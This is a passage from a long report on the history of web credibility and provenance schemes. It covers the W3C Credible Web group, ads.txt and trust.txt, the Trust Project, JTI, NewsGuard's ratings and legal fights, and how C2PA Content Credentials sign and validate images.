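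Weekly meetings resumed that autumn. Two days after announcing the five signals, the group heard a presentation on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, a forerunner of C2PA. After the pandemic began, the group spent four meetings in a row on its response to Covid. The log lists no meetings for almost 14 months after June 2020. The W3C Credible Web Community Group's *Credibility Signals Review Process* page lists one further signal as ready for review and 14 as nominated, but the list of reviewed signals never grew beyond five.

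In 2021 members elected two new chairs, Aviv Ovadya and Scott Yates, a former journalist who had founded several technology companies. That September Yates announced that the group would stop building signals, at least temporarily, and develop a way to test other people's projects for fighting misinformation. He hoped to have a final document about six months after the first meeting.

The group planned six meetings on the test and held at least three, from November 2021 to January 2022. It cancelled the March meeting. The last meeting in the log, on 6 April 2022, was informal and had no agenda. Dates in May, June and July 2022 still appear as "upcoming". The group's page lists no report on the test.

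The group still formally exists, and in 2026 the W3C lists 127 participants from 53 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, with Yates as the only chair. Participants stay on the list until someone removes them, so these numbers are a poor measure of activity. W3C's *Credible Web Community Group* page shows one final report, from 2018, and one draft, the five signals.

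### Why it stalled

Yates gave his explanation in the W3C Credible Web Community Group's *Credibility Group* announcement. He wrote that someone would propose an idea in great detail but stay vague about who would support it or why anyone would adopt it. Members would discuss it, then do nothing because they all had full-time jobs. Eventually some would notice that it resembled their own projects and promote those instead. Yates had seen the same thing in the Coalition's discussions. He added that the group had many technical experts but no journalists and nobody with deep knowledge of psychology or interface design.

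He had just asked to lead the group he was criticising, and he had a competing project, so he may have exaggerated. But the rest of the record fits his account. Hawke's apology shows how much the group depended on one organiser, and in October 2019 alone the group heard about a New York project with around 100 signals for 12,000 news sites and a European project to certify publishers.

The record doesn't show why Google and Facebook never turned their early support into a commitment to use the signals. One likely reason is that they already had their own ranking systems and gained little from a public vocabulary. They also had a reason to keep quiet about which signals mattered, since the group itself recommended secrecy as a defence against gaming. Unless a platform promised to read the data, publishers and annotators had no more reason to provide it than ICRA's webmasters had to label their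 sites.

The signals never became important enough for anyone to game, and few readers probably saw them. The group's experience is therefore evidence about adoption, but it doesn't show how well the vocabulary would have worked if it had been widely used.

### Ads.txt and trust.txt

One item on the 2018 list, ads.txt, was already spreading for reasons unrelated to credibility. The IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, introduced it in 2017 to stop fraud in the automated auctions through which websites sell much of their advertising space. A dishonest seller could pass off space on a junk site as space on a famous newspaper's site.

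With ads.txt, the newspaper posts a plain text file at a fixed address on its own site, listing the companies allowed to sell its ad space. A typical line is `exchange.example, 12345, DIRECT`, which gives the seller, the account number and the type of relationship. Before bidding, the advertiser's software reads the file and can reject any seller that isn't listed.

Bashir and colleagues (2019) followed ads.txt for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*. Among the 100,000 most popular websites, more than 60% of those selling ad space through auctions had adopted it. Enforcement was imperfect, and large exchanges still bought space from unauthorised sellers.

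Advertisers were losing money to counterfeits, so they checked the file, which gave publishers a reason to post it. The file took only a few lines of text. Google's buying tool began enforcing the files in late 2017, but only for sites that had one, so the scheme was useful to buyers before the whole web had joined.

Ads.txt is hard to fake for its intended purpose, because a fraudster can't place a file on a newspaper's website. But it is nearly useless as a credibility signal, because a site full of invented stories can list its authorised sellers accurately and has the same financial reason to do so as a newspaper.

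Yates's own project, trust.txt, copied the form of ads.txt to show which organisations a publisher belongs to. A newspaper lists its press association in a file on its site, the association lists the newspaper in a file on its own site, and software can check that the two agree. An impostor can claim to be a member but can't add itself to the association's list, which makes trust.txt much harder to game than a corrections policy. Its value still depends on the association's standards for admitting members.

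A trust.txt file is about as easy to post as an ads.txt file, but a newspaper without one loses nothing unless a search engine or social network decides to favour publishers that have it. A faulty ads.txt file, by contrast, can lose a newspaper advertising sales the same day.

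## Ratings and transparency labels for news publishers, 2014–2026

The W3C group tried to standardise the evidence about publishers but left others to judge them. Three organisations went further and told readers, platforms or advertisers which publishers met a standard. The Trust Project asks publishers to disclose how they work. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) has auditors inspect a newsroom's procedures. NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites, whether or not their publishers want a score.

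| | Trust Project | JTI | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The project's staff, against a list of required disclosures | An outside auditor, against a published standard | NewsGuard's own journalists |
| Who pays | Mostly donors | Donors and public funds, with publishers paying for audits | Subscribers, advertisers and technology companies |
| Cost to the site | Staff time | Staff time and the auditor's fee | None |
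| Size | Hundreds of news sites | More than 1,000 outlets enrolled, far fewer certified | 12,765 websites rated |

### The Trust Project

Sally Lehrman, a journalist then at Santa Clara University, started the Trust Project in 2014. It settled on eight "Trust Indicators", kinds of information a publisher should give its readers. They cover the publisher's standards and ownership, the reporter's expertise, the type of article (news, opinion or advertising), the sources behind it, the reporting methods, the use of local knowledge, the effort to include diverse voices, and how readers can respond.

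To take part, a newsroom writes any policies it lacks and changes its page templates to display them. It can also repeat the information in hidden code, using Schema.org fields such as `correctionsPolicy` and `ownershipFundingInfo`. The project's staff check that everything is there and then let the site show a "Trust Mark". Donors, including Google and the Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, have paid for much of the project's work.

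The first publishers, including *The Economist* and the *Washington Post*, began displaying the indicators in November 2017. Google, Facebook, Bing and Twitter all said at the time that they would use the indicators or look into doing so. Facebook tested a button that opened a publisher's policies beside its articles. Search engines keep their ranking formulas secret, so a publisher cannot tell whether the indicators' hidden code has ever raised one of its stories in search results.

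Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested the indicators by showing people news pages with and without them. The indicators improved people's opinion of the outlet only slightly. Even a large improvement would have been ambiguous, because a page of policies might improve people's opinion of a dishonest outlet just as much.

The disclosure pages and hidden code are as easy to copy as the corrections policies on the W3C group's list. The Trust Mark is better protected because the project decides who may use it. But it is still an image on a web page, and a reader would have to check the project's member list to spot unauthorized use.

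### The Journalism Trust Initiative

Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, launched the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) in 2018 with partners including the news agency AFP and the European Broadcasting Union. The European standards body CEN published the resulting standard in December 2019. It covers a newsroom's ownership and its procedures, such as how it corrects errors and separates news from advertising, but not the accuracy of individual stories.

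Under JTI, an outlet first answers a long online questionnaire about its procedures, then publishes the answers as a transparency report. It can then hire an independent certification company to check that it does what the report describes, at a price that depends on the outlet's size. Many more outlets have begun the process than have finished it, much as ICRA's database held many more sites than ever carried a label. JTI does, however, publish which outlets have passed an audit.

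The audit makes JTI much harder to game than a disclosure page, because an auditor can ask a publisher with a copied corrections policy to show the corrections it has made. Like TRUSTe, though, the certifiers charge the organisations they certify. A partisan outlet could also pass, because it can follow every procedure and still choose its stories to mislead.

JTI was designed mainly for use by software. Reporters Without Borders has named Bing as a search engine that uses JTI in ranking news. Microsoft says more generally that Bing gets fact-checks and "trustworthiness indicators" from independent organisations, which help it detect information operations early. Neither description includes a figure for how much extra traffic a certificate brings, which a publisher would want to know before paying for an audit.

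### How NewsGuard scores a site

Steven Brill, who founded Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, started NewsGuard in 2018. It rates publishers without waiting for them to apply. By early 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against the FTC.

A NewsGuard analyst judges each site on nine criteria. Five concern its journalism: whether it avoids repeatedly publishing false content, gathers information responsibly, corrects errors, separates news from opinion, and avoids deceptive headlines. The other four concern whether it discloses its owners, labels advertising, identifies who is in charge, and names its writers. The analyst asks the publisher for comment, senior staff check the result, and NewsGuard publishes a score out of 100 with a "Nutrition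 Label" explaining the score. In 2020, a site needed 60 points for a green shield, and more than 41% of rated sites got a red one.

The weights affect how easily a site can game its rating. Under NewsGuard's long-standing scale, the four disclosure criteria total only 25 points, so a site can't get near the 60 needed for a green shield by copying another site's "About us" page. But the criterion on false content is worth 22 points and the one on responsible reporting 18, so a site could fail both, meet the other seven, and finish with exactly 60. Such a site would be unusual, since a publisher of repeated falsehoods is unlikely to be diligent about corrections, but readers who saw only the green shield wouldn't know it had failed those two criteria.

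BetaNews' *Even Microsoft Edge thinks the Daily Mail website is an untrustworthy source* quotes Brill as saying, "We want people to game our system." He meant that a site could raise its score by fixing the faults NewsGuard had listed. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 sites that improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. A site that really starts correcting its errors is gaming the system only in a loose sense, but the count doesn't separate such sites from ones that merely added an owner's name, which a dishonest publisher can do easily.

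Rating websites by human judgement is slow. The average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, more than three times as many as NewsGuard has rated. NewsGuard says its ratings cover 95% of people's engagement with news in its main markets, so the gap matters less for established outlets than for new sites.

### NewsGuard in Microsoft Edge

NewsGuard needed a way to show people its scores, and Microsoft was its most important partner. In January 2019, Microsoft built the ratings into its mobile Edge browser. They were off by default, so users had to turn them on in the settings, although TechCrunch noticed a small blue dot that pointed to the option. BetaNews's headline attributed the *Daily Mail*'s poor rating to Edge rather than NewsGuard. Brill insisted that complaints should go to NewsGuard, but a browser maker that displays another company's ratings can expect people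 to attribute them to the browser.

Microsoft and NewsGuard extended their deal in 2020. Windows Central's *NewsGuard now free on Microsoft Edge as part of expanded partnership* reported that Edge users would get the ratings free on computers and phones. Users of other browsers paid about $3 a month. Microsoft also used the data in Bing, its MSN news service, its AI chatbot and a search tool for schools, according to *How Microsoft Uses NewsGuard to Support its Trusted, Transparent Technology*, which McCoole (2023) wrote for NewsGuard.

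Very few people install a tool to check their own news, even when it is free. In 2020, partnerships with companies such as Microsoft and BT made NewsGuard's browser extension free for more than 200 million people. In spring 2025, its page in the Edge extension store showed a little over 20,000 users, and in May 2026 its Firefox page showed 1,770. These counts leave out people who switched the ratings on in the phone app, and they may miss library computers. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026) says it gave the extension to about 270 public libraries in Italy, France, Germany and Slovenia in 2025.

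Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to Microsoft in late 2024 about its funding of NewsGuard's lessons for schools. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Microsoft for Bankrolling Indoctrination Tool NewsGuard in Schools* accused the ratings of "pushing an anti-conservative ideological agenda". Microsoft distanced itself from NewsGuard in February 2025. It told Cruz that the relationship amounted to one donation, according to The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*. That account is hard to reconcile with the list of Microsoft products that had used the ratings less than two years earlier.

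By late 2025 Microsoft had removed NewsGuard from its advice to schools, and a spokesman told The Daily Wire that the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The Daily Wire, a conservative site that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, had a stake in the story, but it quoted the spokesman directly. The spokesman gave no reason and did not mention Edge. NewsGuard had described the free extension as part of a licence agreement with Microsoft, so presumably no contract covered the free access any more.

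### The 2020 field experiment

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested what happens when people have the NewsGuard extension. The polling company YouGov recruited a sample resembling the American adult population. Between 28 May and 9 June 2020, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension and left the others without it. They surveyed 3,337 people again in late June. The researchers also had records of the websites that 968 of these people visited on a computer before, during and after the test.

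People with the extension saw a green or red shield beside links in Google and on social media, and on the sites they opened. On average, they did not move towards sites with better scores. The researchers measured visits to reliable sites, visits to unreliable sites, the share of each, and the average score of the news people read. None changed by as much as a tenth of a standard deviation, which is well below what social scientists usually call a small effect.

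The extension had almost no effect on beliefs either. In the second survey, people judged ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six false and four true. The extension changed their answers by less than 0.03 of a standard deviation. Its effects on their trust in the media, political cynicism and hostility towards the other party were no larger.

#### Why the averages didn't move

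Most people had little room to improve. More than 65% of those tracked had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the test, and the average score of the news they read was already 87.6. Only 1.5% had an average below 60.

Participants may also have seen few shields, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The researchers knew which pages people opened but not what they scrolled past, so they couldn't count how often anyone saw a red shield, let alone noticed it.

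It is also unclear how many people had the extension. The paper reports that 95% of the treatment group passed a check that it was installed and 80% passed a second check weeks later, but elsewhere puts the share who installed it at 57%. If the lower figure is right, comparing the two groups understates the effect on people who used the extension. The experiment is still a fair test of giving such a tool to the public, because many people would not install it either.

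#### The heaviest users of unreliable sites

Among the tenth of participants who had started with the lowest-scoring news, the extension raised the average score of their news by 5.4% during the test and by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging and the shields lost their colours. A 5.4% rise would bring an average of 65 points to about 68.5.

A tenth of 968 is about 97 people, split between those with the extension and those without. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they tried several others. They found no significant change among older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills, although these groups were more likely to read unreliable news. The effect grew after the ratings disappeared. People may have learned which sites to avoid, as the researchers suggest, or the growth could be noise. The researchers call the result "suggestive",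 which seems right.

NewsGuard (2022) was less cautious, announcing that the study showed its ratings helped those most exposed to misinformation. Crovitz said platforms that adopted the ratings could meaningfully limit the spread of misinformation. Guess, one of the researchers, thought a lasting effect from something so subtle was "quite remarkable", but told Nieman Lab (*Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?*, 2022) that the next study should recruit more people who use such sites heavily. Nobody checked whether the heaviest users came to believe fewer false claims.

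NewsGuard also cited a 2019 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation in which 91% of users found its labels helpful and 63% said they would be less likely to share stories from red-rated sites. In the experiment, too, 94% of those who installed the extension felt neutral or positive about it. But people can like a label without changing what they read. The experiment is a much better guide to the labels' effect because it recorded what people did rather than what they said they would do.

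### Advertisers as the paying customers

Few readers used the extension, so NewsGuard's ratings probably mattered more to publishers through advertising. Companies that buy space in automated auctions often don't know where their ads appear. NewsGuard found that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Kremlin-controlled site. Advertisers and their agencies can use the ratings to exclude such sites or to pick well-rated ones.

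This gave NewsGuard customers who had a reason to pay, just as fraud had given companies a reason to adopt ads.txt. Unlike TRUSTe, NewsGuard didn't depend on fees from the sites it judged. But a poor score could now cost a publisher money even if no reader saw it, so publishers fought the scores.

### Who may rate the press

Most of the pressure on NewsGuard has come from conservatives. Newsmax, a cable channel and website with a low NewsGuard score, campaigned against the company from 2022, and Republican-led committees in Congress opened investigations. But Consortium News, a left-leaning site, also objected to its treatment and sued for defamation in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025 on the grounds that the ratings were protected editorial opinion, without deciding whether they were correct.

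NewsGuard replies that its criteria have nothing to do with politics, and that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These examples show that conservative sites can score well, but NewsGuard chose them, so they don't establish that the scale is fair overall. Comparing average scores for left-wing and right-wing sites wouldn't settle the question either. One side's sites might publish more falsehoods, so a proper test needs an independent measure of accuracy.

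Aslett and colleagues found that NewsGuard had rated 88% of the sites on an academic list of fake news publishers as unreliable, and 99% of the sites on a list of mainstream publishers as reliable. NewsGuard also cites a 2024 study by researchers in Austria and Germany that found no political bias in its ratings. The agreement with other lists shows that NewsGuard's judgements aren't eccentric, but it won't persuade critics who think academics and mainstream journalists share the same blind spots. The hard sites to rate are partisan ones that mix accurate reporting with distortion.

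#### The conflict with the FTC

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner whom Donald Trump made the agency's chairman two months later, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. He argued that a poor rating could cut off the advertising income on which many websites depend. Competing advertising agencies can break competition law if they agree to boycott a publisher. NewsGuard answered that it only published opinions, which advertisers were free to ignore, and that it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep ads off unsuitable sites. The market share figure isn't conclusive, because a small supplier can still matter if the largest agencies use its lists.

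On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since 2018, including its customers' names and its reporters' notes. The company handed over more than 40,000 pages but refused to identify its subscribers. It says the legal bills approached 30% of its income from advertising clients. The same day, the agency sent a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on ads beside extremist posts on X. A court blocked the Media Matters demand in August as a likely violation of free speech, and an appeals court left the block in place in October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

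The FTC also used its power over mergers. In September 2025 it approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic, which created the world's largest advertising agency. The FTC (2025) said its merger order stopped Omnicom from denying advertising money to publishers because of their politics, unless a client expressly asked. The order also covered judgements about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". These phrases closely describe NewsGuard's product, and NewsGuard says the agency added them at Newsmax's urging.

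An advertiser can therefore still ask Omnicom to use the ratings, but Omnicom can't apply them by default. This restriction is significant because agencies run these campaigns on their clients' behalf, and NewsGuard's experience with Edge suggests that few people choose a rating system they have to ask for.

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, arguing that the commission was punishing it for its opinions. On 15 April the FTC (2026) and several states announced action against what they called collusion between the largest advertising agencies. The resulting settlements put Dentsu, Publicis and WPP under nearly the same restrictions as Omnicom. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying that the settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard said the settlements had made things worse, since the restrictions now covered four of the biggest buyers of advertising. U.S.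 Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to try again.

NewsGuard appealed at once, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's lawyer telling the judges that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones". Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed him on what harm the FTC's actions had done to the company.

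## Content Credentials and how signed provenance works, 2019–2026

The companies behind Content Credentials have tried to avoid judging anyone, whereas NewsGuard ended up in court over its judgements of publishers. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the standard should establish only whether provenance data is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, and should not rate the data as good or bad.

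### From two projects to one standard

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019, a few years before AI image generators became popular. Microsoft and the BBC led a similar effort, Project Origin, which aimed to show audiences that a news report had reached them unaltered. Microsoft's first prototype also dates from 2019, according to the company's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*.

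The two efforts combined in February 2021 to form C2PA. C2PA lists its founders as Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic. It published its first specification in January 2022. CAI still promotes the standard and writes free software for it. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) put CAI's membership at more than 3,700, and CAI's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* put it at more than 6,000.

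An 11-member steering committee now governs C2PA, which is legally a project of the Linux Foundation. Most of the big platforms and AI companies joined the committee in 2024: Google in February, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined and named Clement Wolf as chair. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, Publicis, Sony and Truepic hold the other seats. Twitter (which joined in May 2021), Arm and Intel no longer have seats. More than 400 other organisations belong to C2PA, and any of them can take part in the working group that writes the specification.

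C2PA's committee includes makers of cameras and AI generators as well as companies whose apps show people pictures. That gave it a better start than the W3C's credibility group, which never got a platform to commit to its signals. But ICRA also had big technology companies on its board, and this didn't lead those companies to label their sites.

### One photograph from camera to newspaper

Suppose Maya Bell, a photographer for the local paper in Millbrook, takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials.

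#### In the camera

The camera creates a record, which the specification calls a manifest. It begins with assertions, or statements about the picture. Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, in this case "created", and the other contains a hash, a short string that the camera computes from the picture's data. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit string, and changing a single pixel results in a completely different one. The camera can add other assertions, such as its model and a thumbnail.

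The protection comes from three steps:

1. The camera puts the hash of the picture into an assertion.
2. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a summary called the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key.

If a forger paints a car out of the picture, the picture no longer matches its hash. If the forger replaces that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger changes the claim too, the signature fails, and only someone with the secret key can produce a new signature in the camera's name.

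Since version 2.2 of the specification, released in May 2025, signers can leave a file's ordinary metadata out of the hash. If they do, someone could rewrite a caption stored in that metadata and the hash would still match.

Certificates expire, so the camera also needs to show that it signed while its certificate was valid. It can do this with a signed timestamp from an outside service. Bell's camera may have no internet connection in a flood, but other software can add the timestamp later if the certificate hasn't expired. A record without a timestamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires (C2PA, 2025).

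C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities that issue certificates for cameras and software. It wanted control over who could issue Content Credentials, so it didn't adopt the browsers' lists.

The certificate identifies the product that signed, and Bell's name doesn't have to appear anywhere. In its slides, C2PA (2024) said it had removed personal and organisational identity from the core standard, which now covered "The How not the Who".

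#### At the picture desk

Bell's editor opens the picture in Photoshop, crops it and brightens the sky. Photoshop checks the camera's record and notes the result. It then writes a second record containing the camera's record, the edits and a hash of the edited picture, and signs it with its own key.

Nobody can fully recheck the camera's record, because its hash matches a picture that is no longer in the file. Readers have to rely on Photoshop's note that the file passed validation when the editor opened it, so the newest signer matters most. If the editor had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history would omit the crop, but according to C2PA, the next program to sign the file would still implicitly vouch for it.

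An AI generator writes the same kind of record, with a field marking the picture as AI-made. The record can also include the user's prompt as an "input". The user doesn't fill in the record, whereas webmasters who used ICRA's labels had to complete a questionnaire.

#### On the newspaper's website

The paper's publishing system makes several sizes of the picture for phones and computers. It has to sign each one, because resizing changes the hash. To put its name in the record, the paper adds an identity assertion with a second signature, using its own certificate. It can sign the caption, date and location in the same way.

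IPTC maintains a list of verified news publishers so that software can recognise their certificates. It checks that applicants publish news but doesn't judge the quality or truth of what they publish. IPTC therefore has to decide what counts as a news publisher, a question that contributed to the failure of the "news" label in 1997.

IPTC also advises newsrooms to remove all earlier records just before publication and write a new one. The camera's record may contain a location or exact time that could put somebody in danger, and many tools cannot yet remove one detail while keeping the rest. Removing the records protects sources but breaks the chain from camera to reader. Readers in Millbrook would still have to take the paper's word that the photograph is genuine, but nobody could alter the signed picture and still pass it off as the paper's version.

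### What a checker reports

Software that checks a record is called a validator. One open-source validator library, documented on docs.rs, gives a file with a record one of three results. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the trust list. "Valid" means the record is intact but the certificate doesn't come from a listed authority. Any other record is "invalid".

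| What happened to the picture after the last signature | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the signer is on the trust list | Trusted |
| Nothing, but the signer is not on the trust list | Valid |
| Someone changed one pixel | Invalid |
| A website shrank the picture but kept the old record | Invalid |
| Someone removed the record | No record |

An "invalid" result is poor evidence of deceit because the validator cannot tell whether a change was malicious. A social network that compresses a picture breaks the hash, just as a forger does. The validator may report the provenance as unknown if a record uses features from a version it doesn't support.

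A forger has no reason to leave a broken provenance record in a picture, because removing it makes the picture look like any other that never had one. C2PA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against complete removal. Checking for a record is most useful to someone who already expects one, such as a picture editor who knows that the newspaper's own photographers sign everything.

### Recovering a lost record

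Platforms often remove provenance records without malicious intent, so C2PA added two ways to recover them. Both work only if someone has stored a copy of the record in an online database.

A watermark is an identifier that software hides in the picture before publication. A validator that finds no record can use the identifier to retrieve a copy of the record from the database. A fingerprint is a description of the picture's visual features. Software computes it without changing the picture and searches the database for similar ones. Fingerprints are therefore useful for pictures without a watermark, but two similar photographs can have similar fingerprints. C2PA recommends that a person look at the match before relying on it.

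Either method can survive cropping, colour changes or a screenshot, but a record recovered this way is weaker evidence than an intact one. The recovered hash belongs to the original file, so it won't match a cropped or compressed copy. The link between the copy and the record depends instead on a statistical match, which can pick the wrong record or miss the right one. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original with the record so people can compare it with the copy.

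Watermarks also involve a trade-off between openness and security. If a company publishes its method, attackers can work out how to remove the mark, but if it keeps the method secret, other companies can't read the mark without its help. Adobe's TrustMark is open, and IPTC says it can prevent only accidental loss. The specification currently requires validators to query every watermarking service on C2PA's list, one by one. An open watermark that points to the right service would avoid most of those queries, but the proposal is still only guidance.

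Google puts both Content Credentials and its own watermark, SynthID, in images from Gemini, and OpenAI has announced that it will use SynthID too. Combining methods makes sense because they fail in different ways. Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* summarises Young and colleagues' conclusion that no single method can prevent digital deception.

### What a valid record proves

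A record that validates as trusted proves that whoever controlled a particular signing key signed these assertions about this file, that an authority on the trust list had certified the key, and that nobody has changed the assertions or the file's protected content since. If the Millbrook paper added its identity, the record also shows that the paper signed the caption.

The record doesn't prove that Bell took the picture, that the flood was real or that the caption is accurate. Some assertions may not come from the signer, because the software can gather statements from elsewhere when it builds the record. The specification distinguishes these from the signer's own statements, but a reader who sees a small icon on a picture is unlikely to know about the distinction.

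A photographer can stage a scene with actors, or photograph a print or screen showing a fake. The camera's record that it took a photograph will still be accurate and its signature valid, so better cryptography would not help.

#### Keys and faulty devices

The proof also fails if someone steals a signing key or gets a device to misuse it. The certificate authority can then revoke the certificate to signal that it should no longer be trusted. Validators must check whether the camera signed before or after the revocation, which is another reason for the timestamps. But a thief may have had the key for months before anyone noticed, so even earlier signatures can come under suspicion, including those of honest photographers whose cameras depend on the same certificate.

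In 2025 Nikon revoked certificates because a flaw let one of its cameras put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken. The fault was in what the camera would sign, and a validator could not detect it because the signature itself was mathematically sound.

In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) showed an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA has defined. This one demonstration shows that the claim "captured with a camera" can be false even when every check succeeds, though it doesn't show that such forgeries are common.

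#### The specification itself

Other criticism concerns the standard's design. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the specifications, concluded that they do not achieve the security goals C2PA claims for them, and advised against relying on Content Credentials where the stakes are high. A design flaw would be more serious than a faulty camera, because a company could follow the specification exactly and still not get the promised protection.

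IPTC says that recent versions have fixed the problems people found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. It also reassures publishers that NIST and the "Five Eyes" intelligence agencies have reviewed the underlying technology, pointing to two documents that C2PA cites as independent reviews.

That description is too favorable to both documents. NIST's document surveys many techniques. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain, recommends the technology but explicitly leaves out the technical details of using it securely. Neither replaces the kind of analysis that Golaszewski and colleagues carried out.

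### The conformance programme

C2PA addresses badly built products mainly through its conformance programme, which began in 2025. It based the programme's requirements on a list of threats it had published since version 1.0, before the Nikon case. C2PA (2026) says the programme helps ensure that any product displaying a Content Credentials badge handles the data accurately.

A company that wants its camera, editing program or validator on C2PA's public list signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that the product follows the specification. Products that create records must also meet security requirements for protecting their signing keys, the environment they run in, and the picture and assertions before signing. Certificate authorities must meet separate requirements to get on the trust list.

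Before issuing a certificate, the authority examines the product's design and evidence of its security at that moment, then records its security level in the certificate. In principle, a newspaper or court could therefore give more weight to a picture from a better-protected camera.

This is a real improvement on P3P, where Internet Explorer accepted the word `HONK` as a privacy policy. It is also an improvement on C2PA's own earlier practice, when it kept an unofficial trust list internally. But several things remain outside the programme:

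- It examines products, so it doesn't check whether the people using them stage photographs or write false captions.
- Publishers' identities depend on a separate set of certificates and lists, including IPTC's.
- A passed inspection cannot rule out a flaw that someone discovers later, as the Pixel case shows.
- It cannot make a platform keep the record or display it.

Cameras already on the market are another difficulty. IPTC says that Leica and Nikon cameras use older versions of the standard, and a photographer may keep a camera for many years.

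C2PA also has a conflict of interest, because Google, Sony and Adobe sit on its governing committee and make products of the kind it assesses. TRUSTe's record shows what can happen when a certifier has little reason to turn its clients away. C2PA publishes its requirements and a list of the products that have passed, so outsiders can test those products, as Buchanan did with one. Removing a committee member's product from the list after a serious failure would be a stronger sign of independence.

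### The privacy objection

A record detailed enough to establish where a picture came from can also help someone find the person who took it. Kaye and Dixon (2025) examined this risk for the World Privacy Forum in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) summarises their warning that the public widely misunderstands C2PA as a way to detect deepfakes, while its builders are quietly adding a new layer of data collection to the world's media. Kaye and Dixon also look at how this data collection connects to identity systems, digital wallets and outside databases.

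*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a more concrete example from the human-rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses software that writes Content Credentials because her foreign distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country, as people do with most software. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The details she entered during installation could identify her, even though she has never used AI.

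WITNESS generally supports rules on AI transparency, so this isn't an attack on provenance itself. The filmmaker in its example could refuse to use the software, but she would lose her distributors, which weakens the claim that the system is voluntary.

C2PA replies that names are optional under its core specification. Software can also redact sensitive details, and C2PA describes a case much like the filmmaker's, in which a human-rights organisation removes a witness's identity from footage of police violence before using it as evidence. In the specification, C2PA "strongly" encourages developers to let creators control what goes into the record.

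The reply is a fair description of the standard, but the filmmaker's safety depends on her software. Its developer is encouraged, but not obliged, to offer the choice and to explain it while she is filling in a form. Redaction doesn't help much yet either, because many tools don't support it properly.

IPTC recommends that people at risk work through a trusted news organisation, which can verify who they are and then sign the footage itself. It quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." This would suit the filmmaker if she already knew a newsroom she trusted, but a bystander who uploads a video directly to social media has no newsroom to sign it.

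Checking a record can also reveal information about the reader. Some records are stored on outside servers, and C2PA acknowledges that links to them could be used to make a reader's software "phone home". Searching for a record by watermark or fingerprint may involve sending the whole picture to the company that runs the database. C2PA lets each operator set its own privacy policy. A service can reduce the risk by having the reader's device extract the identifier and send only that.

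### What a signature adds to a self-declared label

The American policy research organisation RAND published a commentary called *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. The technology consultancy Rubin Lake cites it in its assessment *Digital Provenance* as a warning against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver.

C2PA says that Content Credentials are not a cure-all for misinformation, but some of its language invites people to read them as proof that content is true. Its explainer describes a badge showing users that a picture and its provenance are "authentic and intact". In C2PA's glossary, authenticity means that software can verify that certain facts are free from tampering. Most people would take an "authentic" photograph of a flood to mean that there was a flood. People misread Chrome's padlock in much the same way.

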